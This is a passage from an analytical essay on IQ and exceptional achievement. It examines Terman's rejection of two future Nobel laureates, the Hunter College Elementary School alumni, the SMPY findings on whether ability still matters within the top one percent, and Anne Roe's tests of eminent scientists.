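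The scores are more informative than the rejections. Nature (2016) gives Shockley's as 129, which agrees with the account that he missed the cutoff by 11 points. Gwern dates his known scores to the age of eight or nine, so he probably took the test at least two years before the main search began. A score of 129 is just under the childhood average of 132 that the model predicts for laureates who average 145 as adults. About 1 child in 38 scores 129 or higher on a modern scale. Under the model, a score of 129 is about six times as likely for a future laureate in that group as for a child picked at random.

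That factor of six is probably too high. Children usually took Terman's test because a teacher had already picked them out, and a score of 129 is not unusual among such children. Old-style scores also ran high. Still, this anecdote, which people use against IQ tests, seems to support them slightly. A future laureate with a score of 100 would have been a much bigger problem for the tests.

Terman's rejection of two future Nobel laureates is not evidence that children with IQs just below 140 do as well as those above it. Testing that would require following both groups and comparing their rates of success, and Terman did not follow the children he rejected.

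### The simulation by Warne, Larsen and Clark

Warne and colleagues addressed the same criticism by simulating Terman's sampling procedure. They started with a population of 168,000 candidates that included two future laureates. They modelled how reliable the IQ scores were and how Nobel status depends on IQ, then estimated the probability that Terman would have selected one or both laureates.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) found it unlikely that Terman would have identified the future Nobel laureates William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, mostly because the prize is so rare and he required such a high IQ. They considered changes to his method that would have caught one or both boys, but judged none practical. They concluded that the missing laureates are not a fatal flaw in intelligence testing or in Terman's study. Gwern, citing an earlier version of the work, reports that the study should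 miss at least one of the two more often than not.

The illustrative model helps show why no practical change would have worked. If laureates have an average IQ of 145 and the childhood test correlates 0.7 with adult IQ, Terman would have had to lower his cutoff to about 123 for an even chance of identifying both boys. About 10,000 of the 168,000 pupils would then have qualified, more than six times as many as he followed and 5,000 for every laureate. A better test would not have been enough either, since even a perfect one with a cutoff of 140 would identify both boys only 40 percent of the time.

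The simulation is weaker as evidence about IQ itself, because it assumes a link between IQ and winning a prize, and Terman's critics dispute the size of that link. The result depends heavily on this assumption: in the illustrative model, with the correlation at 0.7, the chance that Terman would have selected at least one of the boys is 19 percent if laureates have an average IQ of 130, 49 percent if it is 145 and 80 percent if it is 160. "Unlikely" describes the first figure but not the last. The simulation shows that the story of the two boys is compatible with a substantial link between IQ and prizes, but not that the link exists.

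A second difficulty is that the population of 168,000 counts every pupil in the schools of Terman's main search, although most never took a test. Treating them all as candidates for testing makes Terman's chances look better than they were. On the other hand, Shockley may not belong to this population, since he seems to have taken his test before the main search started.

Terman's records also contain errors. According to Gwern, Warne reported that 2.7 percent of the sample, or about 41 children, qualified only because of scoring errors. Their correct IQs went as low as 106. Scoring errors must also have excluded some children who should have qualified, but it is hard to say how many because nobody re-scored the rejected children's tests.

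Warne and colleagues add that predicting eminence requires a variety of cognitive and non-cognitive measures. That is plausible, but the simulation doesn't show it, because it covers only a single IQ cutoff. Extra measures also wouldn't change how rare laureates are. The average person has a one in a million chance of winning, so even someone identified as 1,000 times as likely to win would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

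### Hunter College Elementary School

The second well-known group without a laureate, pupils of Hunter College Elementary School in New York, had much higher scores. Since the 1940s the school has admitted only gifted children, whom it selects at about four or five years old by an individual IQ test. In 1988, the psychologist Rena Subotnik and three colleagues surveyed former pupils from 1948 to 1960, when most were in their forties, and reported the findings in the book *Genius Revisited* (1993). Gwern summarizes the results at length.

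Classes had about 50 pupils each, about 600 in all, and 210 of them returned a questionnaire. Their childhood IQs on the old Form L-M averaged 157 and ranged from 122 to 196. The school had kept only the parents' addresses, so the researchers checked these against the 1988 Manhattan telephone book. That method favours families who had not moved, so it could easily have missed a physicist who had gone to California, although a Nobel laureate would almost certainly have been noticed.

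The respondents had done very well by ordinary standards.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| PhD, law or medical degree | 68% | 40% |
| Median income, 1988 | $75,000 | $40,000 |
| Highest income, 1988 | $500,000 | $169,000 |

More than 80 percent of the group had at least a master's degree. Among the men, 16 percent were professors, 18 percent doctors and 20 percent lawyers. In a 1989 paper, Subotnik and others reported that only 40 percent of the men had a PhD, law or medical degree, but their percentages add up to 107, and the men's occupations fit the higher figure better.

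Subotnik and her colleagues were nevertheless disappointed. Their book mentions no winner of a Nobel or a Pulitzer, and they conclude that there were "no superstars" and "only one or two familiar names". James Gallagher's foreword says the group contained "no creative rebels to shake society out of its complacency". They look for the cause in the school and in the pupils' temperament. The school may have dampened ambition by playing down competition and grades, or there may have been too much competition, as some alumni complained. Many respondents said they had deliberately avoided the most demanding careers, and the book suggests that these respondents had weighed the sacrifices of eminence and sensibly chosen pleasant lives.

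Gwern replies that the lack of laureates needs no explanation. His first argument is the base rate. To expect one science laureate among 600 alumni, each would need a 1 in 600 chance of winning, more than 1,600 times the national rate. Even then, the school would have a 37 percent chance of producing none. Getting that chance below 5 percent would require an expected three laureates from twelve years of one small school.

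Gallagher makes a similar point in the same foreword. He writes that few people of the kind he was looking for are alive in any era, and that a particular elementary school is very unlikely to have taught one of them. This did not change the book's general conclusion.

Gwern's second argument is regression to the mean. He takes the correlation between an IQ score at about five and adult IQ to be 0.5 or 0.6 at best. Children regress towards the average of the population they come from, and he sets that at 110 because about 62 percent of the alumni were Jewish and researchers often put the Jewish average near that figure. The estimate is then

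110 + 0.5 × (157 − 110) = 133,

or 128 if the starting point is 100. Many people dispute estimates of group averages, but a figure above 100 is reasonable here in any case, since the parents who entered four-year-olds for this test were hardly a cross-section of New York. Gwern calculates that only about 5 percent of 600 such children, or 32 people, would have had adult IQs above 157.

Other figures for young children support the same conclusion. David Lohman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, told a journalist that only about a quarter of four-year-olds who score 130 or more would do so again at 17. Converting the Form L-M scores to the modern scale would lower Gwern's estimate further. If the modern equivalent of 157 were 140, the same formula would give 125.

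The illustrative model supports Gwern on the Nobel Prize. With a correlation of 0.5, a child who scores 157 is 27, 97 or 270 times as likely as the average person to win, depending on whether laureates average 130, 145 or 160. The expected number of laureates among 600 such children is 0.02, 0.06 or 0.16, so the chance of having none is between 85 and 98 percent. If laureates average 145, the school would need about 200 years of classes to produce one. Allowing for the spread of scores around 157 raises the expected number of laureates, but converting the scores to the modern scale lowers it by more.

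The authors' disappointment extended beyond Nobel Prizes, but Gwern's strongest numbers cover only the prizes. If the kind of eminence they had in mind occurs in one person in 10,000, and IQ predicts it as steeply as it predicts prizes in the middle version of the model, the 210 respondents should have included about two such people. The book's one or two familiar names would match that rather well, but the one-in-10,000 base rate is invented. In a survey of this size, a moderately disappointing group would look the same as a normal one.

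The survey also could not test the book's explanations. It had no comparison group, such as children who narrowly missed admission or children with similar scores who went to ordinary schools, so it cannot show that the school dampened anyone's ambition. Gwern points out that the pupils took further tests throughout their schooling, so records of falling scores may have existed, although the researchers reported none. He allows that repeated practice could have hidden a decline. The alumni who chose family life over a demanding career may well have given something up, but people of any IQ make that choice.

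Gwern tries to check his account against Hunter College High School, which selects most of its pupils by an examination at about age 11. He expected its graduates to keep far more of their childhood lead than the elementary school's graduates, and so to become eminent more often. Wikipedia lists 96 notable people for the high school and about five for the elementary school. Gwern concludes that a graduate of the high school was about eight times as likely to be listed on Wikipedia, almost exactly the ratio his regression formula predicts.

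The agreement between the predicted and observed ratios is less impressive than it looks. The observed ratio of eight seems to rest on an earlier count of three notable alumni for the elementary school. If the count is five, and the high school's intake by examination is 3.5 times the elementary school's, the ratio is between five and six. His prediction of eight assumes that scores at 11 correlate .95 with adult scores, which is higher than most studies find, and that the high school's pupils also averaged 157, for which he has no data. The notable people include actors and rappers as well as scientists, and the two lists cover many decades in which the schools' size and admission rules changed.

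Even so, the direction of the difference fits with how unstable IQ is before the age of seven. Gwern also mentions larger selective schools that have produced laureates, such as Stuyvesant in New York, which has four, one of them an economist. If Stuyvesant graduated about 700 pupils a year for a century, its three science laureates would be about 43 per million graduates. At that rate, 600 Hunter alumni would have had a 2 to 3 percent chance of including a science laureate. Gwern concludes that a school hoping to select the children who will become the ablest adults should test them at 11 or later, when scores predict adult rank much better.

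## Whether more ability still matters within the top one percent

Lewis Terman's test had too few hard questions for the older children he studied, and Hunter College Elementary School tested its pupils at four or five, when scores are still unstable. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, avoided both problems in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which he founded in 1971. He gave the SAT to children of about 12 or 13 and followed those who did exceptionally well.

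SMPY supplies most of the evidence on the threshold hypothesis, the claim that above some IQ, usually 120 or 130, more IQ adds nothing to achievement. If so, a child in the top 1 in 10,000 would have no better prospects than a child in the top 1 in 100. The study's directors reject the hypothesis, and their reading list, Vanderbilt University's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022), puts the relevant papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". Their data support them on doctorates, papers and patents, but there is much less data on major achievement.

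### Groups and cutoffs

The mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT are each scored from 200 to 800. In the first searches, a score of roughly 390 in maths or 370 in verbal put a 13-year-old in the top 1 percent. The top 1 in 200 scored at least 500 in maths or 430 in verbal, and the top 1 in 10,000 scored at least 700 in maths or 630 in verbal.

Stanley tested a first group in 1972–74 and a second in 1976–78. A third group, from 1980–83, had to reach 700 in maths or 630 in verbal before turning 13. In 1992 the project added 714 doctoral students from 15 leading American science and engineering programmes, whom it uses mainly for comparison. It also added more adolescents in the 1990s. Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022) gives a total of more than 5,000 people. Camilla Benbow, who joined as Stanley's graduate student, and David Lubinski now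 direct the study at Vanderbilt.

Stanley selected mainly on mathematical reasoning because he wanted to find future scientists, whereas Terman had used a general test. SMPY therefore doesn't measure IQ directly. Lubinski and Benbow treat the sum of the two SAT scores as a good measure of general intelligence among able students, and estimate that nearly everyone in the third group had an IQ of 160 or more. That estimate depends on the same extrapolation as any other IQ of 160, so it is safer to rely on the SAT scores.

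### The top 1 percent at about 50

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed 1,037 men and 613 women from the first two groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014). All had scored in the top 1 percent in maths at about 13. The two groups were 53 and 48 years old on average when surveyed.

About a third of the group had doctorates, compared with just under 2 percent of Americans. A quarter had published at least one refereed article, 8 percent had a patent, and 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university. Another 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known companies. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 articles, obtained 681 patents and received $358 million in research grants.

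A small part of the group produced most of the articles and patents. If a quarter of the group wrote all the articles, those authors averaged about 18 each. The patent holders averaged about five patents each. Roughly 72 percent of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. If less successful people were less willing to respond, the true rates are somewhat lower, though still far above the national rates.

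### The top 1 in 10,000 at about 40

In a 2013 paper, Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported what 320 members of the third group had achieved by about age 38, using a survey from 2003–04 and searches of the web and publication databases about five years later. Vanderbilt University's *Who Rises to the Top* reports that 142 of them had doctorates and that the group had made 820 contributions in software and patents. Their success was very uneven. Seven people received nearly $20 million of the group's $25 million in grants, and one person produced 500 musical productions, more than half of the group's total.

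Researchers from SMPY and Duke University then repeated the study with 259 people from a separate talent search, Duke's Talent Identification Program. They had also reached the top 1 in 10,000 in ability by age 13, in the 1980s and 1990s. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center reports that 37 percent had doctorates, 7.5 percent had tenure and 9 percent had at least one patent by age 40.

| Outcome | Top 1 percent in maths, about age 50 (1,650 people) | SMPY top 1 in 10,000, age 38 (320) | Duke top 1 in 10,000, about age 40 (259) |
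|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one refereed publication | 25% | 24% | 39% |
| At least one patent | 8% | 15% | 9% |

The Duke results confirm that early scores at this level are associated with very high rates of success. The two top groups differ by more than chance would easily explain, especially in publications, though some of that difference may come from how the researchers searched.

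The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For the two top groups combined, compared with the top 1 percent, the odds ratios are about 1.4 for a doctorate, 1.5 for tenure at a research university, 1.3 for a publication and 1.6 for a patent.

These ratios are modest for such a large gap in test scores. They understate the gap in achievement, because the top scorers had about ten fewer years to earn tenure or file patents. In their early thirties, 44 percent of the SMPY top group had doctorates, compared with about 26 percent of the first two groups, an odds ratio of 2.2. But 79 percent of the 320 were men, compared with 63 percent of the 1,650, and men in these generations were more likely to enter the careers that lead to patents and tenure. A fair comparison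 needs people the researchers selected and followed in the same way.

### Quarters of the top 1 percent

Lubinski and Benbow ranked more than 2,300 SMPY participants by their combined maths and verbal scores at age 13 and divided them into four equal groups. More than 25 years later, they compared the groups on doctorates, publications in science or literature, patents, and incomes in the top 5 percent of the country. The top quarter had been much more successful than the bottom quarter, although the bottom quarter had also done much better than the general population.

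On a normal curve, the lowest quarter of the top 1 percent has an average IQ of about 136 and the highest quarter about 147, a gap of 11 points. The gap in SMPY was probably wider, since the study deliberately recruited extra people from the extreme top. In the Nobel model from the previous section, with laureates averaging 145 and a correlation of 0.7 between childhood and adult IQ, an 11-point gap at age 13 makes a prize four or five times as likely.

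An earlier analysis by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, covered 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 percent. By 33, those who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to have doctorates, high incomes, patents and tenure at a leading university. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes 18 participants with tenure-track posts in maths or science at top 50 US universities. Their maths scores at 13 averaged 697, almost exactly the cutoff for the top 1 in 10,000, compared with 539 for boys in SMPY's first group.

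Among people in the top 1 percent with the same highest degree, those with higher maths scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) reports this pattern in a sample of 1,586 people, separately for those with a bachelor's, a master's and a doctorate. The comparison matters because high scores help people get into selective universities and doctoral programmes, which might themselves account for the papers and patents. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern remains after allowing for the quality of the university.

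This result makes it unlikely that high scores matter only because they open doors. Other explanations remain possible, since a high maths score at 13 also reflects how much mathematics a child has learned and how much the child enjoys it. People who like mathematics more often go into engineering and physics, where patents and papers are a normal part of the job. Counts of patents and papers miss what a brilliant surgeon or judge achieves.

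### Mathematical, verbal and spatial ability

Two people with the same total score can have different strengths, and SMPY's researchers found that these strengths predict the kind of work people go on to do. In the top 1 in 10,000, those who wrote novels or published in the humanities had usually scored higher on the verbal test than on the maths test at 13. Those who published in science or held patents had usually scored higher in maths. This held even though almost all of them were able enough for either career, since 94 percent of the 320 people in the group were in the top 1 percent on their weaker test.

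In the late 1970s, 563 participants also took tests of spatial ability, the ability to picture and rotate objects in the mind. By age 48, 160 of them had published a refereed paper or obtained a patent. Lubinski and Benbow report that SAT scores explained 10.5 percent of the variation in the kind of creative work these people had done, and that adding spatial ability raised this to 18 percent. Patent holders tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while those who had published scientific papers were high in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability.

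The spatial results may help explain why Terman's heavily verbal test missed a future inventor of the transistor. They also mean that a single IQ score predicts scientific work less precisely than the same person's separate ability scores. The 18 percent figure describes only which field people succeeded in, so it is little evidence of how important their work was.

The SAT had too low a ceiling for some of these children. The 21 members of the third group who took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in maths before age 13. If achievement keeps rising with ability beyond the top 1 in 10,000, the SAT would be a poor way to detect it, because so many of them scored near the maximum.

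### How many reached major achievement

Most of these outcomes fall well short of major achievement, and the share of participants who count as major achievers depends almost entirely on the threshold used.

| Standard | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 1,650 people, about age 50 | 8%, or 1 in 12 |
| "Eminence" in a career | 677 people, by age 50 | 12%, or 1 in 8 |
| Tenure at a major research university | 1,650 people | 4.1%, or 1 in 24 |
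| Tenure at a top-50 American university | 1,650 people | 1.8%, or 1 in 56 |
| MacArthur "genius" grant | 1,650 people | 1 person |

The second row comes from a 2019 study by Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow. Their definition of eminence included being a full professor at a research university, a senior executive at a very large company or a distinguished lawyer. Only some of these outstanding careers involve major scientific work. By a similar standard, 20 percent of the elite doctoral students whom SMPY followed for comparison had become eminent in science or engineering by age 50.

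Vanderbilt University names three prize winners among the study's participants, all from the top 1 in 10,000. The mathematician Terence Tao won the Fields Medal in 2006. The economist Susan Athey was the first woman to win the John Bates Clark Medal, the leading American prize for younger economists, and the economist Colin Camerer received a MacArthur grant in 2013. Three winners among more than 5,000 participants is a rate of about 1 in 1,700, or about 1 in 5,000 counting only mathematics and natural science. These are minimum rates, because the researchers protect participants' identities and other winners may not have been named.

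A rate of 1 in 5,000 is still thousands of times the Fields Medal rate in the general population, but it is based on one person, Tao, and would have been zero if he had never taken the test. The absence of a science Nobel in the published follow-ups is also weak evidence. For the 579 people in the two top groups, the model from the previous section predicts 0.06, 0.3 or 1.0 laureates over a lifetime, depending on whether laureates average an IQ of 130, 145 or 160. The researchers last counted these people's achievements when they were about 40, and very few scientists have won a Nobel by that age.

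Famous names from other talent searches are even weaker evidence. The NZ Herald, citing Wai, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the singer Lady Gaga all attended the Center for Talented Youth at Johns Hopkins, which grew out of Stanley's work. Such programmes have tested so many children that we should expect a few celebrities among them, and nobody has published a matching list of alumni who did nothing remarkable.

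The first participants are now in their mid-sixties, so they could still win scientific prizes. Lubinski (2026) lists a 2025 paper with Noreen and Benbow on how participants look back on their education, and two papers in preparation, one on what intellectually prodigious people contribute to their communities and one on parenthood and income. Judging by their titles, none of the three is a new count of major achievements.

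### Life outcomes in the general population

When SMPY's researchers reject the threshold hypothesis, they are defending their own finding, so data from outside SMPY are valuable. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) combined four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Each study had tested a representative group in their youth and later recorded their education, work, health and social lives. Wai had trained with SMPY's Lubinski and Benbow, so the authorship is not fully independent, but none of the data came from SMPY.

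According to a summary, *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* found that higher ability went with better results on most outcomes. The paper also looked for a point above which ability stopped helping or started to do harm. A few outcomes fit a bent line better than a straight one, but the bends explained less than an additional 1 percent of the variation and did not reappear in the other studies.

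Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, cites another result in the same paper as evidence against this. Brown and his colleagues split the top 10 percent of scorers into upper and lower halves and compared them on 214 outcomes. The halves differed significantly on only 20, compared with 48 when the top 20 percent were split. Hoel adds that the effects were small and that some favoured the lower half, and he concludes that IQ differences stop mattering at high levels.

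About 11 of 214 comparisons would come out significant by chance alone, so 20 significant results is not impressive. But one would also expect a weak result if ability kept helping at a steady rate, because the two halves of the top 10 percent differ by only about 9 IQ points on average. The groups may also have been small. If each comparison used one study of about 12,000 people, each half contained about 600.

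If the link between ability and a typical outcome were a straight line with a correlation of .07, the top 20 percent should show about 49 significant differences across the 214 outcomes, and the top 10 percent about 25. The actual counts were 48 and 20. If ability stopped mattering at the top 10 percent, the second count should have been about 11, so the result is somewhat closer to the straight-line prediction. This check is rough because the outcomes surely vary in how closely they follow ability, and some people have missing data.

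The same arithmetic supports part of Hoel's case. A correlation of .07 is very weak. If the typical correlation were .2, more than half of the comparisons within the top 10 percent should have been significant. Either most of these outcomes depend little on ability anywhere on the scale, or they depend on it less near the top. Either way, knowing that someone has an IQ of 131 instead of 122 barely helps predict how that person's life will go.

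### Top earners in Sweden

Hoel also mentions a study of 59,000 Swedish men in which ability seemed to level off at high wages. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the men's wages with their scores on the compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then stayed flat at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than men who earned slightly less. Big Think concludes that cognitive ability helps people only up to a point.

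That lesson does not follow, because the researchers asked how able the highest earners are, while the threshold hypothesis concerns how much the ablest people achieve. These questions can have different answers, as they do for prizes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of men in a high wage band got there through selective professions and have an average IQ of 118, while the rest got there through a family firm or a lucky investment and average 108. The band's average is 117. In the band above it, half the men come from the professions and average 120, and half got there through family firms or luck and average 108. This higher band averages 114, even though abler men still earn more within the professions.

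The Swedish result shows that wealth is a poor sign of exceptional ability, but it is less relevant to science, where the most important work rarely brings the highest salary. Swedish military records also use a nine-step scale whose top step covers about 4 percent of men, so a man in the top 1 in 25 can get the same score as one in the top 1 in 10,000.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ on three points that determine whether anyone could detect a benefit from very high ability.

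| Study | Range of ability it can compare | Outcomes | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubinski and Benbow, quarters of the top 1 percent | Top 1 percent up to about 1 in 10,000 | Doctorates, papers, patents, high income | 2,300 | Top quarter clearly ahead |
| Brown, Wai and Chabris | Whole population, few people in the top 1 percent | 214 outcomes across ordinary life | 48,558 | Steady rise overall, weak differences within the top 10 percent |
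| Swedish conscripts | Whole population, no distinctions within the top 4 percent | Wages | 59,000 | Average ability flat among top earners |
| Feldman's reanalysis of Terman's group | Above 180 against the rest, on old-style scores | Careers and life histories | 52 | No important difference |

The effect of extra ability within the top 1 percent depends on the outcome measured. Nearly everyone in this group can finish a degree, and most can hold a professional job, so extra ability can't raise those rates much. Patents and research posts are rare even in this group, so extra ability may make a much larger difference to who gets them.

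A test's ceiling can make ability seem to stop mattering above a certain level. Everyone above the ceiling gets the same top score, so their scores can't be used to predict which of them will achieve more. SMPY's participants would have shown this pattern if they had taken the SAT at the usual age.

Even a large sample can include too few people at the extreme top. Brown and his colleagues had 48,558 people, of whom about 490 would be in the top 1 percent and about five in the top 1 in 10,000. SMPY had far fewer people, but nearly all of them were in the top 1 percent. If 10 percent of the top quarter and 5 percent of the bottom quarter held patents, a researcher would need about 430 people in each quarter to have a good chance of detecting the difference. SMPY had about 575 in each.

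Major scientific achievement is too rare for existing studies to show whether more ability still matters within the top 1 percent. If 1 in 1,000 people in the bottom quarter of that group did major scientific work, and 2 in 1,000 in the top quarter did, detecting the difference would take more than 23,000 people in each quarter, or about 94,000 in all. That is nearly 20 times as many as SMPY has ever followed. No prospective study has tested the threshold hypothesis for Nobel-level work, and none is likely to. Anyone arguing against a threshold at that level has to extrapolate from papers and patents.

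A threshold is an extreme version of the more reasonable idea that the benefit of each additional IQ point could shrink as ability rises without ever reaching zero. SMPY's results are strong evidence against the benefit ending at 120 or 130, since its participants start at about 135. They are much weaker evidence about whether the gain from 150 to 160 is as large as the gain from 130 to 140.

### Whether SMPY's help made the difference

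According to Nature, Stanley wanted to nurture the children's talent as well as study it. The project arranged enrichment programmes and encouraged participants to skip grades or take college courses early. This was much more help than Terman's recommendation letters provided.

Lubinski and Benbow believe that helping able students move through school faster helps them achieve more. They cite two studies that tracked participants for 25 years and found that those who had moved faster later published more than equally able participants who had not. If they are right, SMPY's high rates of achievement partly result from its own advice. But the studies may overstate the effect, because participants were not randomly assigned to faster or slower schooling, and keen children are more likely to choose to move ahead.

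Comparisons with people who never had the help suggest that it did not produce the overall result. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared 380 people from the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 of the elite doctoral students. By their mid-thirties the two groups were about equally successful, for example in winning good academic posts. Universities had chosen the doctoral students for their record at about 22, using far more information than the single test result at 12 that identified the other group.

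The same paper includes figures from Project Talent, a national survey of American high-school students that began in 1960 and offered participants no special schooling. Among men in its top 1 percent, 30 percent earned doctorates, compared with 28 percent of men in SMPY's first two groups. Among women, the rates were 5 percent in Project Talent and 24 percent in SMPY. Most of that increase is probably because American universities and professions opened to women between the two studies.

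These comparisons concern the overall level of achievement. Special programmes may also explain part of the difference between the top and bottom quarters, because they usually admit children by score. If the highest scorers received the most help, some of their later lead came from it. Duke's results don't settle this, because its Talent Identification Program also ran summer courses for the children it found. Still, it is hard to believe that ability made no difference by itself, because general-population studies, whose participants received no such help, also show achievement rising with ability at least up to the top 10 percent.

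## Test scores of eminent scientists and Nobel laureates

The studies that followed high-scoring children include too few prize winners to show how able a typical laureate is. Another approach is to test scientists who are already eminent. In the late 1940s, Anne Roe, an American clinical psychologist, made the most thorough attempt, giving difficult tests to 64 leading American scientists. People on both sides of the argument about IQ and genius still cite her results.

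### How Roe chose her scientists

Roe (1952), in *A Psychologist Examines 64 Eminent Scientists*, explains that she drew up lists of researchers in each field, partly from the membership rolls of scholarly bodies, and had panels of experts rate the names. Some people on her lists declined, including 3 of the 23 biologists she approached. The final group was all men, with 20 biologists, 22 physical scientists and 22 social scientists (14 psychologists and 8 anthropologists). *A Study of Imagery in Research Scientists* (Roe, 1951) reports that they were between 31 and 60 years old, with an average age of 47.7, and that most belonged to the National Academy of Sciences or the American Philosophical Society.

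Roe did not publish her subjects' names, but the American Philosophical Society holds her papers. The physicist Steve Hsu reproduced an inventory of them in *Roe's scientists* (2013). The inventory lists 60 names, excluding a duplicate and Roe herself, so about four subjects are missing.

At least 11 of the 64 scientists Roe studied won a science Nobel. Edward Doisy, Hermann Muller, John Northrop and Wendell Stanley already had theirs when she began. Edwin McMillan won in 1951, as she was publishing her results, and Linus Pauling, George Beadle, Julian Schwinger, Robert Mulliken, Luis Alvarez and John Van Vleck won later. All 11 were among the 42 natural scientists, a rate of about one in four. The other 22 were psychologists and anthropologists, whose fields have no Nobel.

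Writers on both sides have misdescribed Roe's scientists. Hsu called them "not quite at the Nobel level" in *Annals of psychometry* (2008), while Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who doubts that very high IQ scores mean anything, calls them all Nobel Prize winners. Hoel also calls Roe a Harvard professor, but she didn't join Harvard until 1959, according to Feminist Voices' *Anne Roe*, and a US Public Health Service grant funded the study.

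Two scientists in Roe's sample had also been considered for Lewis Terman's study of gifted children. Terman accepted Robert Sears, but Alvarez was one of the two future laureates he turned away. Alvarez could appear in the later sample because Roe selected adults for their discoveries, whereas Terman selected children for one test score.

### The tests and the conversion to IQ

No existing test was hard enough for Roe's subjects. Roe (1949), in *Psychological Examinations of Eminent Biologists*, reports that William Turnbull of the Educational Testing Service, which runs the SAT, compiled a new one for her from difficult questions. It had separate parts for verbal, spatial and mathematical reasoning. In one section of the verbal part, the scientists had to pick from four words the two most nearly opposite in meaning.

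The physicists who tried the mathematical part of Roe's test solved nearly every problem, so she gave it only to the other groups. The study therefore has no usable mathematical scores for physicists, who presumably relied on mathematics most.

Roe's test was new and had no norms, or scores from other people to compare against. She later obtained results from doctoral students at Columbia University's Teachers College who took both her test and ordinary IQ tests, and used them to convert the scientists' scores into approximate IQs.

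| Test | Lowest | Median | Highest | Share of people at or above the median, on a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 121 | 166 | 177 | 1 in 185,000 |
| Spatial | 123 | 137 | 164 | 1 in 150 |
| Mathematical (no physicists) | 128 | 154 | 194 | 1 in 6,300 |

The first three columns of figures are Roe's. Hsu points out that the three lowest scores are unlikely to belong to one person, so nearly everyone in the group was probably very strong in at least one area.

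The raw scores, the numbers of points before any conversion, differed a good deal between fields.

| Field | Verbal | Spatial | Mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical physicists | 64.2 | 13.8 | – |
| Experimental physicists | 46.6 | 11.7 | – |
| Biologists | 56.6 | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| Psychologists | 57.7 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| Anthropologists | 61.1 | 8.2 | 9.2 |

Hsu calls these figures medians, but a median of whole-number scores cannot end in .6 or .2, so they are probably averages. The theoretical physicists scored highest on both tests they took. The experimental physicists had the lowest verbal scores of any group, and included the only two scientists in the study with verbal IQ estimates in the 120s. The anthropologists ranked second on the verbal test and last on the other two.

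Some of the differences between fields reflect what each field demands, and some reflect age. Hsu reports a correlation of about .4 between age and lower spatial scores, so the older groups would have done better on that test when they were young. With 8 anthropologists and 10 experimental physicists, one or two unusual scores can also move a group's average by several points.

### Hoel's objections

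Hoel argues that we can learn almost nothing from Roe's figures because her test had no norms when she chose it, and it is unclear how many students were in her comparison group or how the scores were converted to IQ. He also notes that the scientists got many questions wrong. He thinks we can honestly conclude only that they did well, but not amazingly well, on a set of SAT questions.

The complaint about raw scores is the weakest of these. A raw score means little without knowing how other people do on the same questions. A score of 57 is impressive if the average doctoral student gets 40 points, but poor if the average is 60. Turnbull chose hard questions so that very able people would miss some, because a test on which everyone gets nearly every question right cannot rank them. Hoel quotes one of Roe's sample questions, in which the answer is the pair "precarious" and "stable", and finds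 it easy. But test makers tend to use easy questions as examples, and one question is little evidence of how hard the rest were.

His doubts about the conversion are much better founded. Roe (1953), in *The Making of a Scientist*, warned readers that its assumptions "have not been specifically checked for these data". She described the method only in general terms, but the simplest conversion of this kind is

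estimated IQ = *M* + *S* × (*x* − *m*)/*s*,

where *x* is the scientist's raw score, *m* and *s* are the students' average and standard deviation on Roe's test, and *M* and *S* are their average and standard deviation on an ordinary IQ test. This gives a scientist who is two standard deviations above the students on one test a score two standard deviations above them on the other.

Any error in *M* shifts every estimate by the same amount. Hoel notes that Roe mentions an average IQ of 140 for PhD students, which he finds hard to believe. If she used that figure for *M* and the Columbia students really averaged 125, all her estimates are 15 points too high. The medians would then be 151 for verbal, 122 for spatial and 139 for mathematical ability.

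The formula also treats the two tests as if they measured the same thing. Suppose the students averaged 130 with a standard deviation of 10, and a scientist scored two standard deviations above their average on Roe's test. The formula gives an IQ of 150. If the tests correlated at 0.6 among the students, the best prediction of that scientist's score on the ordinary IQ test would be 130 + 0.6 × 20, or 142.

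Age causes a third problem. IQ ranks people against others of the same age, and the scientists were probably much older than the students. Vocabulary usually keeps growing well into middle age, while speed at spatial puzzles declines. Comparing men in their late forties with doctoral students would inflate the men's verbal IQs and lower their spatial ones. This may explain part of the 29-point gap between the verbal and spatial medians.

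The highest IQ estimates are implausible given the size of the world's population. According to Hsu, two geneticists and a psychologist each solved 27 of the 30 mathematical problems, which Roe's conversion turned into an IQ of 194. On a normal curve, about one person in 5 billion scores that high, and the world had about 2.5 billion people in 1950. The typical scientist in these groups solved about 15 problems and had an estimated IQ of 154, so each further correct answer added more than 3 IQ points on average, and one or two careless mistakes would have lowered the top three scores by several points.

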